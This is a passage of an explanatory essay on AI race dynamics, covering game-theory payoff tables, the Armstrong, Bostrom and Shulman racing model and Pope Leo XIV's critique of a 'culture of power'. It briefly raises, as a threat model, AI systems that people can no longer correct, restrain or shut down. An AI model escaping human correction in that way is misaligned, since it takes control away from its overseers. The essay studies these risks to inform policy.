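# The race to build more capable AI and the critique of the "culture of power" behind it

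## What an AI race is and who is in it

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states try to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Frontier developers are the companies working at or near the highest capability yet reached. To stay there, they need skilled people, data and, above all, compute, which is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips and is expensive, so there are few frontier developers.

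Competition often benefits customers, but it can also create race dynamics, in which each competitor's speed, or expected speed, pushes the others to go faster or accept more risk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. Yet each of them has a reason not to slow down first, since, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company may reason that a rival will then press ahead. Some critics, including Pope Leo XIV, look for the cause elsewhere. His May 2026 encyclical placed the race within a "culture of power".

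### Three competitions under one word

Companies compete with one another for customers, investors and researchers. The prize is commercial, and the loser forfeits a market or its funding.

Governments compete for power over one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces the rivalry between the United States and China to the belief, held by some, that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It might soon follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that handles most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. A state that thinks its rival could gain such dominance has reason to hurry even if it wants only to be safe. International relations scholars call this a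 security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe and lead them to respond in kind. John Herz coined the term in 1950, and the political scientist Robert Jervis published its best-known analysis in 1978.

Armed forces are in a narrower race over weapons and command systems. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, includes one in which the defence minister of a mid-sized state negotiates with its main rival over drones that can find and kill without human confirmation. Neither country needs a frontier developer or superintelligence for such drones. The military race also carries different dangers. Rendall and colleagues worry that automated warfare would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and that a weaker nuclear power might hand launch decisions to a machine.

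These contests reinforce one another, but evidence about one is often weak evidence about another. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the think tank gave as an example a roadmap to superintelligence from Alibaba's chief executive, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The roadmap shows that a Chinese company is competing, but it is much weaker evidence that the Chinese state is racing. Rendall and colleagues do not think the state is racing, at least not yet and not for superintelligence.

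### The competitors in December 2026

Three American developers lead the commercial field: Anthropic with its Claude models, OpenAI with ChatGPT, and Google with Gemini. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, would already drop OpenAI from the list, because it loses far more money than Anthropic, whose stock market debut has made OpenAI's own harder. This judgement is more about funding than models, and ChatGPT still dominates among consumers. Meta and xAI, which makes Grok and now belongs to SpaceX, also train models but in Pejic's view lack influence in the market. The leading Chinese laboratories include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the electronics maker Xiaomi. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it overtook models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta on a widely used index of test scores, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1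 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Kimi is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives its score as 55, against 58 for the best Claude model and 53 for the leading models from OpenAI and Google. The field is therefore close, at least among models that outsiders can test. The American and Chinese governments are also involved, funding research, buying systems for their armed forces and setting rules for the industry.

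### From a prize to a risk for everyone

The argument that racing is dangerous depends on a series of linked claims, each of which could be wrong on its own. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gave the fullest early statement of it in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

The argument begins with first-mover advantage, the extra gain that goes to whoever reaches a capability first. The first company can patent its methods or keep them secret, win customers who then find it costly to switch, and take first pick of scarce chips, data and researchers. But Askell and colleagues concede that arriving late also has advantages. A latecomer can copy the leader's research, watch what the market wants and wait until the regulations are clear. Some business scholars think these advantages usually outweigh those of moving first. If that is true in AI, companies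 gain less from speed and the rest of the argument is much weaker.

Fear that a rival will win comes next. A company will feel this fear if it values first place more than second and believes others are hurrying. A false belief that a competitor has cut its testing can have the same effect as a true one, and the company's response may then lead the competitor to cut its testing.

Testing a model and fixing any problems it reveals takes people, chips and months that could go into a faster release. If one company cuts its testing, its expected place in the race improves and the others' places get worse, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. This is a race to the bottom, in which each party lowers its safety standards because the others do or may. Askell and colleagues think it could continue until winning was worth almost nothing to the winner. If all the companies cut testing, they may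 hold much the same positions as before, but with riskier products. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe a possible example in which one company announces a breakthrough and its competitors respond with their own releases, cutting short the evaluations they had planned.

Less testing means more risk only if the testing would have caught something. That is easy to accept for an ordinary product, but for frontier AI the argument depends on alignment, the unsolved technical problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race shortens the time available for this work, draws money and people away from it, and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to share what they learn. They most fear that people will lose control of an AI system and no longer be able to correct, restrain or shut it down.

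Lastly, some of the harm falls on people outside the race. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a brake fault in more than 8,000 vehicles. A brake failure can injure a pedestrian who never bought the car. A company takes such injuries into account only to the extent that courts, regulators or angry customers make it pay, and no court can collect more than the company owns. A catastrophe could cost far more than that, so even a company that expects to pay for its mistakes has reason to give too little weight to the worst ones.

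Drug makers also gain from reaching the market early, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and cautious buyers make failure expensive for the company. Grey and Segerie thought in September 2025 that AI still lacked most of these restraints. I take this as a warning against assuming that competition always erodes safety, since the same pressure to be first has quite different results under different rules.

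### What a payoff table can show

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose either to take care, by testing fully before release, or to hurry. The numbers are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and A's comes first in each pair.

| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care and 4 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 0 by taking care and 1 by hurrying. So A does better by hurrying whatever B does. B can reason the same way, so both hurry and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by taking care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is one form of collective action problem, in which each party's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would.

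The game changes if a developer that hurries while the other takes care gets 2 instead of 4. If B takes care, A now does best to take care as well, since that gets it 3 rather than 2. If B hurries, A still does best to hurry. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, a good one in which both take care and a bad one in which both hurry. Which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

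A's trust in B can be expressed as *p*, A's estimate of the chance that B takes care. In the stag hunt, taking care is worth 3*p* to A and hurrying is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should take care whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, taking care is still worth 3*p* but hurrying is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), so A does better by hurrying even if A is certain that B will take care.

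In a stag hunt, it may be enough for developers to show one another credibly what they are doing, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by fining careless releases. Askell and colleagues observe that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but not vice versa. They also note that when the same parties meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation and the promise of future cooperation can make a prisoner's dilemma behave much like a stag hunt.

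Liability could lower the payoff for hurrying alone from 4 to 2. So could a disaster that strikes the winner along with everyone else, which is why loss of control matters so much to the argument. Roussel and colleagues, who model two states choosing whether to race or pause, put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. If we apply that figure to the table and assume that a catastrophe takes 10 from each side's payoff, hurrying alone is worth 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 10 = 1.9. This is less than the 3 from mutual care, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. But holding back alone is still a mistake, because the careful party's caution does not protect it from the other's accident. Its payoff drops from 0 to −1.5, while each side gets −0.65 if both hurry. If a second racer doubled the chance of catastrophe to 30%, though, mutual hurrying would be worth −2.3, and A would do better to hold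 back even alone.

Much of the disagreement about which game the competitors are playing is disagreement about how bad a disaster would be, how likely it is, and how evenly the harm would be shared. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma, with each state's security equal to its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. That formula leaves out shared catastrophe, so in this model a state that pauses alone must lose. GT-HarmBench classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that Jervis analysed the security dilemma as both games. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, racing is the stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low, restraint is the stable outcome when it is high, and either is possible at levels in between.

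The table includes only A and B. Two developers could both take what they consider enough care and still impose more risk than the public would accept. A collective action problem can also benefit outsiders, as when a price war hurts the companies in it but lowers prices for their customers.

### A finishing line, or none

It also matters whether the race ends. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several goals the companies might be racing towards, including AGI, the best model, the best test scores and self-improvement. Most of these goals have no end point, since someone can always build a better model.

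The most serious candidate is recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor without human help. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that some people expect it as early as the summer of 2027. If each system built a better one faster than rivals could follow, a lead of a few months might become permanent. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite doubt this because they think espionage would soon wipe out any such advantage.

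A race with a finishing line is close to a game played once, because competitors can't punish a cheat in a later round. The temptation to cut corners is greatest near the end, when the systems are also most dangerous. Open-ended rivalry gives competitors time to build trust or retaliate, and a leader with a comfortable margin has less reason to trade safety for speed, though the race can still be hard if the margin is thin. The record so far looks more like open-ended rivalry. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model only 93 days behind the best closed ones on 3 December. But competitors act on what they expect, so a developer convinced that the finishing line is close will behave as if it is.

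These are all arguments about incentives. Evidence is needed to settle whether racing leads developers and states to take more risk than they would without a rival, and whether they race out of fear of the other side or for the profit and power that the people in front hope to gain.

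## The papal critique of a culture of power

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV attributes the race mainly to a desire for dominance. The work is an encyclical, which is among the most authoritative kinds of teaching document a pope can issue, according to *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026). Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on industrial workers with which Leo XIII began modern Catholic social teaching. Leo XIV presented the new encyclical at the Vatican on 25 May. It has more than 42,000 words, in numbered paragraphs, and much of it concerns schools, work, slavery and war rather than AI.

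Leo builds his critique around two stories from the Bible. The people of Babel raise a tower to make a name for themselves and end up scattered. Nehemiah rebuilds the ruined walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a section to repair. Leo writes in paragraph 9 that people have to choose between these two ways of building, not between accepting technology and refusing it.

### The race for algorithms and data

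The critique of the AI industry starts in paragraph 92 with what Pope Francis called the technocratic paradigm, in which people make decisions based on "efficiency, control and profit alone". Because of the word "alone", the critique covers a company that releases a medical model early only to beat a rival, but not one that does so because patients need it.

In paragraph 95, Leo writes that large companies, more often than states, control the platforms, infrastructure, data and computing power of the digital world, and so set the terms on which everyone else gets access. When a few companies hold that much power, he argues, they tend to escape public oversight. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse sees the same worry in secular critiques of corporate power. Leo proposes to judge the arrangement by the principles of Catholic social teaching, which he lists in paragraph 96. They include human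 dignity, the common good and subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should not make decisions that smaller ones can make for themselves.

In paragraph 106, Leo argues that technology grows faster than norms, safeguards and institutions, so a slower pace "in adopting AI" can be responsible care for humanity rather than opposition to progress. That passage concerns adopting AI, not training it. In paragraph 107 he calls more broadly for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", but he does not propose a halt to frontier training in either paragraph. Apart from any risk of accidents, he also argues for public control because a small group would still have chosen the values even if engineers solved alignment.

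In paragraph 110, Leo writes of "disarming" AI, which he wants to free from a mentality of armed competition that he finds in the economy as well as in the military. He says a desire for "geopolitical or commercial dominance" drives "a race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets." For him, disarming AI means rejecting the idea that technical power confers a right to govern, ending monopolistic control, and opening the technology to public debate.

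Some of these aims may conflict. Breaking a monopoly and widening access could bring in more competitors, who might then race harder, so a less concentrated race would not necessarily be slower. Leo does not discuss this possibility.

### What the culture of power covers

The phrase "culture of power" comes from chapter five, not from those paragraphs. Leo opens the chapter by turning from AI's effects on society to war. In paragraph 188 he defines the culture of power as a condition in which resources and "the ability to dominate" tend to set the agenda and the criteria for decisions, so that the common good recedes and strategic interests count for more than the suffering of peoples at war. He says this culture grows by normalising war, pursuing ever greater military power, exploiting the weakness of international institutions and encouraging the "false realism" of believing there is no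 alternative.

In paragraph 193, Leo writes that arms makers and the countries that supply weapons profit from conflict, and that the arms market becomes "an autonomous driving force behind military decisions". He doesn't mention AI there, but in paragraph 197 he connects the same scenario to weapons that use AI, and asks for strict ethical limits, partly to avoid a race to develop such weapons.

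Paragraphs 201 to 203 concern multilateralism, the practice of settling matters through institutions that many states share. Leo argues that after 1989 governments trusted markets to spread peace and democracy and failed to build a political framework to match. The result was a disorderly world of several powers that mistrust one another. States weaken or bypass the courts that could settle their disputes, and they neglect disarmament and trust-building. Each competitor therefore has less reason to believe that the others will act cautiously.

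Press accounts differed over how much the critique was about AI. Winfield and colleagues reported for the Associated Press that Leo had denounced the "culture of power" driving the AI race, especially in remote warfare. *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love* (2026), a report from the launch, linked the phrase to war, growing arsenals and polarisation. Clare Coffey, in *The Future Belongs to Those Who Resist It* in The New Atlantis, interpreted the phrase more broadly still, as another name for Babel.

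The best support for the Associated Press version is paragraph 185. There Leo describes the spread of a culture of power and a clash between "opposing imperialisms", then adds that there seems to be no limit to the race for more powerful technologies or for control over them. He calls the force behind the race "a dehumanizing ambition". The culture of power and the race both involve domination, but Leo does not write that the first drives the second. That inference from his text is reasonable for states and armed forces and looser for companies competing for customers. Leo does write that this culture "infiltrates society", which could include companies, but the examples he develops are about war and politics. Applying the phrase to OpenAI or Anthropic means combining chapter five with paragraph 110.

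In paragraphs 204 and 205, Leo attacks as false realism the belief that war is an inevitable part of human nature and the conclusion that it would be irresponsible not to prepare for it. He answers that it is irresponsible to resign people to war and dismiss dialogue as utopian. He comes closest to making this argument about AI in paragraph 106, where he warns that without law and oversight, those who control data and computing power will present change as "necessary and inevitable".

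Whether such realism is false depends partly on which game the race resembles. In a stag hunt, fatalism can be self-fulfilling, so persuading people out of it would help, whereas in a one-off prisoner's dilemma persuasion alone would change nothing.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Leo never sets the argument out in steps. For the AI race, a fair reconstruction looks like this.

| Step | Kind of claim | Paragraphs |
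|---|---|---|
| States and companies race in AI largely to gain or keep dominance. | Empirical | 110, 185 |
| A few companies control the computing power, data and platforms, with little public oversight. | Empirical | 5, 95 |
| AI advances faster than the norms, safeguards and institutions meant to govern it. | Empirical | 106 |
| Technical power gives nobody a right to govern, and human dignity and the common good should set the direction. | Moral | 96, 110 |
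| Alternatives exist, because people can slow the technology and negotiate limits that each side can verify. | Empirical | 107, 205, 218 |
| Everyone who can help to change a harmful course shares a duty to do so. | Moral | 212 |
| So governments, developers and citizens should slow AI where safeguards lag, open control of it to the public and negotiate an end to the race. | Conclusion | 106, 107, 110, 200, 221 |

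Leo offers little evidence for the claim about dominance. He infers the motive from conduct, but a security dilemma can produce the same conduct in states that want only to be safe. The two motives should lead to different behavior once rivals have verifiably slowed down. A developer racing out of fear should be glad to slow down too, while one that wants to dominate would see a chance to pull ahead.

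The conclusion could hold even if fear were the main motive, because safeguards would still lag behind the technology and alternatives might still exist. The remedy would change, though, because frightened competitors mostly need proof that the others have stopped, while ambitious ones need somebody able to stop them.

The claim that alternatives exist matters far more. In National Catholic Register's *A Hopeful Document*, Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame who chairs Meta's oversight board, says the encyclical presents AI's harmful consequences as "far from inevitable". Leo's grounds for that view are partly religious and partly historical. He writes in paragraph 210 that Christians see the present as an opportunity for conversion and not as fate, and he recalls in paragraph 194 that the threat of nuclear destruction once led governments towards détente and disarmament talks. A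 secular reader can accept the history without the theology, but paragraph 194 also contains a bad precedent. The treaty banning nuclear weapons came into force in 2021, and Leo concedes that it may remain largely symbolic because the major nuclear powers have not joined it.

### An admission from inside the industry

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads research into the inner workings of its models, spoke at the Vatican launch. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that every frontier laboratory, including Anthropic, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named the need to survive as a business, pressure to keep up with the most advanced research, rivalry between states, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He said that good intentions do not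 remove these incentives, so the industry needs outside critics whom they cannot influence.

Olah's admission is useful evidence because he knows how a frontier developer makes decisions. But it is quite general, with no example of a test that Anthropic shortened or a release that it hurried, and an admission that covers every laboratory does little harm to any one of them. His words support the claim that the pressures exist, but not any estimate of how much risk they add. They also do not favour ambition over fear as an explanation, since his list allows for both.

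Olah and Leo also differ in outlook. Olah said Anthropic had found a conviction among religious and cultural leaders that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". That wording leaves the technology's arrival unquestioned. In paragraph 238, Leo says he wants schools to teach that technological change does not follow a predetermined path.

The invitation drew criticism. Winfield and colleagues reported that some people took it as papal approval at a time when Anthropic was suing the Trump administration. The administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to give the armed forces unrestricted use of it. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute compared the invitation to a papal audience with a head of state, which recognises power without endorsing it.

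### Objections to the encyclical

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks Leo has focused on the wrong danger. In a post in MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Warns Against Big Government Control Over AI* (2026), Sacks praised the Pope's attention to human dignity. But he asked how anyone would stop governments with sweeping powers over AI from using those powers to censor, surveil and control citizens, and called this "the real alignment problem". According to Tech Brew's *AI gets a papal smackdown*, he also gave a lukewarm acknowledgment of Leo's concern about AI dominating people.

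Leo can reply that he opposes concentrated power in any hands. In *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley*, DiResta, Hale and Patja (2026) suggest that the whole encyclical can be read as opposing centralised power, not technology. The principle of subsidiarity also supports this reading, and in paragraph 181 Leo asks for institutions capable of "regulating without stifling, and protecting without taking over". Christopher Hale, who writes the newsletter Letters from Leo, notes that Sacks invests in firms that would gain from lighter regulation. Those investments are a reason to check Sacks's argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

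Leo's own account of the world makes Sacks's objection stronger than Sacks made it. In chapter three Leo calls on politics to slow the companies down, but in chapter five he describes governments as pursuing supremacy, ignoring courts and serving the arms trade. Such a government would be a poor regulator of a technology it hopes to use against its rivals. Leo's call for independent oversight in paragraph 106 is the right sort of response, though he does not explain how the overseers would stay independent of a state that is in the race.

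Asked on Fox Business why Pope Leo was commenting on AI, US interior secretary Doug Burgum said he hadn't known that "tech editorializing was part of the role of being Pope" and moved on to electricity prices, according to Mediaite's *Trump Official Throws Shade at Pope Leo for 'Editorializing' About AI*. Leo had already answered this objection in paragraph 3 of the encyclical. He recalls there that critics told Leo XIII to leave worldly matters alone, and that Leo XIII replied that the gospel cannot overlook people's actual lives. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reported that Leo said at the launch, "We do not possess technical answers", but added that the Church has a wisdom about human beings to offer. This answers Burgum's remark, but Leo still has to argue like anyone else that dominance drives the AI race, because that is a question of fact on which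 he has no special authority.

In the same interview Burgum dismissed protests against data centres as "foreign-directed propaganda" from competing nations, according to Catholic World Report's *Pope's AI warnings come as Americans grapple with data center expansions*. A Gallup poll in March had found that 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre in their area. Foreign governments may well spread such propaganda, but opposition this widespread can be explained without it. Burgum's remark is a fairly plain example of sorting complicated issues into "friend or foe", which Leo warns about in paragraph 202.

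Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, responded more warmly. He told NBC News that he had read "bits and pieces" and that what he had read sounded "very profound", as America (2026) reported. Vance had earlier criticised the Pope for weighing in on the war in Iran, a dispute that PBS NewsHour's *Pope Leo warns AI should be disarmed in manifesto on potential dangers* also mentions. He now said that moral principles never change but their application does, and that new technologies mean "you have to update 'just war' doctrine", as National Catholic Register's *Vice President Vance* (2026) reported. Leo goes further in paragraph 192, calling the just war theory outdated because people have too often used it to justify any kind of war, though he keeps a strict right of self-defence. In praising Leo for applying old principles to new weapons, Vance made no commitment on the AI race.

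Dean Ball, the organising author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, was one of two other critics who thought that Leo had not taken the technology seriously enough. In posts reproduced in Letters from Leo's *The Grand Humbling*, he wrote that people are building machines smarter than themselves in the fields of thought they care about most. Ball called this prospect "a kind of grand humbling for humanity" and thought Leo had avoided it by insisting on what AI cannot "really" do. In his view, the Church had taken on the job of a European regulator when people needed it to explain where human meaning comes from. Hale replied that Leo spends most of the encyclical on that question.

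Yuval Levin of the American Enterprise Institute made the more developed case in *Idols of the Valley*, published in The New Atlantis. Leo XIII wrote late in the nineteenth century, when anyone could see what industrial capitalism was like, and Leo XIV is writing near the start of a comparable change. Levin complains that Leo XIV defines AI almost entirely by what it lacks. Leo writes in paragraph 99 that these systems have no body, no experience and no conscience, and that they do not understand what they produce. Levin finds these claims too confident from someone who says he cannot define the subject. He also thinks Leo misses what is new about the models, which is that people can now direct computers in ordinary language.

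Leo's best defence is paragraph 98, where he warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date and that even its designers have a limited understanding of how it works. His argument about the race does not need paragraph 99, because someone owns a model whether or not it understands anything, and that ownership matters more as the model becomes more capable.

Still, Leo's low estimate of the technology weakens his case in one respect. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) compares parts of the encyclical to an AI ethics paper from 2022 and faults him for not taking truly transformative AI seriously. He describes the race as a contest over who will dominate whom. In paragraph 110 he says that technology must not dominate humanity, but he then discusses monopolies, not systems that nobody can correct. He therefore leaves out the reason for restraint most likely to persuade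 a competitor with no interest in charity, which is that a disaster could harm the winner too.

Matthew Walther, the editor of the Catholic magazine The Lamp, objects that the encyclical is too mild. In a *New York Times* essay, excerpted at length in New Savanna's *Eh?* (2026), he describes the rise of AI as "unambiguously evil" and is tempted to call the encyclical naive. He asks readers to imagine Leo XIII inviting John D. Rockefeller to hear him speak on the dignity of labour. The Week's *AI* quotes him as saying that the moral of Babel is "Don't build it!" In The Lamp's *We Have to Do It Ourselves*, he complains that Leo XIV makes AI sound like food dye, a product that needs suitable regulation. He adds his wife's suggestion that the Pope could at least have restricted it in Catholic schools.

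That suggestion is a good one because Leo could have followed it without negotiating with anybody. On the larger point, Leo replies that technology can heal, connect and educate, so refusing it entirely would give up real goods. Refusal also does little about the race. Walther hopes for a Christian culture that grows up around the Mass and resists reducing life to usefulness. Such a culture might protect the people inside it, but Anthropic and the Chinese laboratories would carry on much as before.

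### Whether one side can disarm alone

The hardest objection is that a rival may refuse to stop. The Patriot Post (2026), a conservative American publication, writes that restricting AI during a race with China sounds "like tying one arm behind our backs". This objection is serious even for someone who doesn't believe the West must win, because in the previous section's payoff table, a developer that takes care while its rival hurries gets nothing.

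The objection misdescribes what Leo asks for. He calls for "a shared framework", including at the international level, to curb the technological arms race (paragraph 200). He also recommends a "healthy realism" that starts by identifying interests, fears and constraints and then works through "credible institutions, verifiable guarantees, patient negotiations" (paragraph 218). People ask for verifiable guarantees when they do not trust each other. The "culture of negotiation" in paragraph 221 likewise means dealing with opponents, and Leo adds in paragraph 224 that diplomats should talk even to parties whom others consider illegitimate.

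The practical worry is still partly justified, though. Paragraph 200 ends a passage on weapons, so the framework the pope has in mind covers AI in war, not the training of a general-purpose model in a commercial data centre. Paragraph 218 is about peace between states. Paragraph 106 calls for a slower pace and paragraph 107 for a political brake, but neither makes this conditional on rivals doing the same. A country could follow some of that advice alone with little disadvantage, for instance by giving people the right to have a human review an automated loan decision. But if independent oversight of a frontier developer delays releases, a competitor can exploit the delay.

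Guarantees also need enforcement. Unless the game is a stag hunt, catching a cheat changes little if no penalty follows, so guarantees depend on institutions that can impose one. Leo himself describes those institutions as weakened, and in paragraph 226 he says the United Nations needs profound reform. Walther also doubts that the leaders needed exist. In his experience, the "authentic realist" is not to be found "above the level of, say, a councilman in an ailing medium-sized city". He is joking, but Leo names no government that currently behaves as he recommends.

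He also does not say what a state should do about frontier AI if it offers a fair agreement and its rival refuses. His text does allow a distinction between two similar-sounding positions. A government that offers to stop when its rival does, and explains how each could check, is being realistic in the sense of paragraph 218, while one that proposes no agreement because it says none could ever hold comes close to the fatalism of paragraph 205. If a government keeps citing its rival but never offers terms, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is afraid of losing or simply wants to win.

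## Mathematical models of racing and safety

Most mathematical models of an AI race treat a developer that hurries out of fear the same as one that hurries in order to dominate. Either would lose a great deal if a rival won, and the models include only the size of that loss, which the modellers call enmity. The models can show how much risk a given amount of enmity would produce, and what else about a race would raise or lower that risk.

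### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a model that many later authors start from. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

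A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the upper limit μ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on precautions would rarely change who wins, but when μ is close to zero, skimping is almost the only way to get ahead.

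In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams face the same choice, so in equilibrium they all choose the same safety level *s*, and no team gains by changing its level alone. To find *s*, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others stay at *s*.

If a team raises its score by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Whatever the best rival scores, the team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of length μ, so the chance that it had been falling short by less than ε is ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *s* to the team and replaces a rival's win worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a gain of *es*. The total expected gain is therefore ε*es*/μ.

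But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That costs it ε/*n*. At the equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

*es*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With μ = 1, it produces these results:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
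| ***e* = 1** | safety 0.5, disaster 50% | safety 0.2, disaster 80% |
| ***e* = 0.5** | safety 1, disaster 0% | safety 0.4, disaster 60% |

With two teams and *e* = 1, each team wins half the time with an AI that works half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If one team cut its safety to 0.4, it would win 59.5% of the time but expect only 0.238. If it raised its safety to 0.6, it would win 40.5% of the time and expect 0.243, so neither change helps. Both teams would expect 0.5 if they agreed on full safety, but then either could cut its safety to 0.8, win 68% of the time and expect 0.544. This is the same collective action problem as in the payoff table, except that teams choose from a range of safety levels instead of two options.

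The table shows no chance of disaster because, with *e* = 0.5, two teams only just reach full safety. A third team would lower every team's safety to two thirds and raise the chance of disaster to one in three.

Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be. Suppose a team values a safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 0 and a disaster at −9. Losing to a safe rival then takes away 1 of the 10 points between the best outcome and the worst, so *e* is 0.1. With μ = 1, up to ten such teams would all choose full safety. Competitors who believe that a disaster could kill everyone, and who could accept a rival's victory, should therefore race quite carefully. Leaders who would find losing supremacy nearly as bad as a disaster have an *e* close to 1. In this model, the culture of power that Leo XIV criticizes would raise *e* by making leaders see defeat that way.

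The model is weaker evidence that racing causes risk than it looks, because Armstrong and colleagues assumed that all the danger comes from rivalry. A team with no rivals would choose *s* = 1, since the only drawback of precautions in the model is losing ground in the race. A real company might hurry even without competitors, to be paid sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) addresses this by splitting the incentive to race into discounting (the preference for getting benefits earlier), the developer's disregard for the hazard it imposes on others, and the effect of the contest itself. A fair estimate of how much risk racing adds would need a similar division.

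### Why knowledge can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team learn its own capability, *x*, but not the others'. Each team now sets its safety at *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a limit of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. For two teams with *e* = 1, a team's safety is half its capability.

If every capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* = Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 if its lead is 0.3, and takes no precautions if the teams are tied.

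The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 1, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **μ = 1, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **μ = 2, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their capabilities. A team that doesn't know its chances behaves like an average team, but one that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. The order of the other two columns changes because the danger arises in different situations. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means all the others are even weaker. When all capabilities are public, the winner is dangerous whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are strong. As μ grows, the chance that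 all the teams are weak shrinks faster than the chance that two of them are close.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers effectively had no information about any team's capability, including their own, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. This is much less true of companies whose released models get public test scores within a few points of each other.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, doubted that the team with the best score always wins. They kept Armstrong's set-up for two states but added luck. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

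exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

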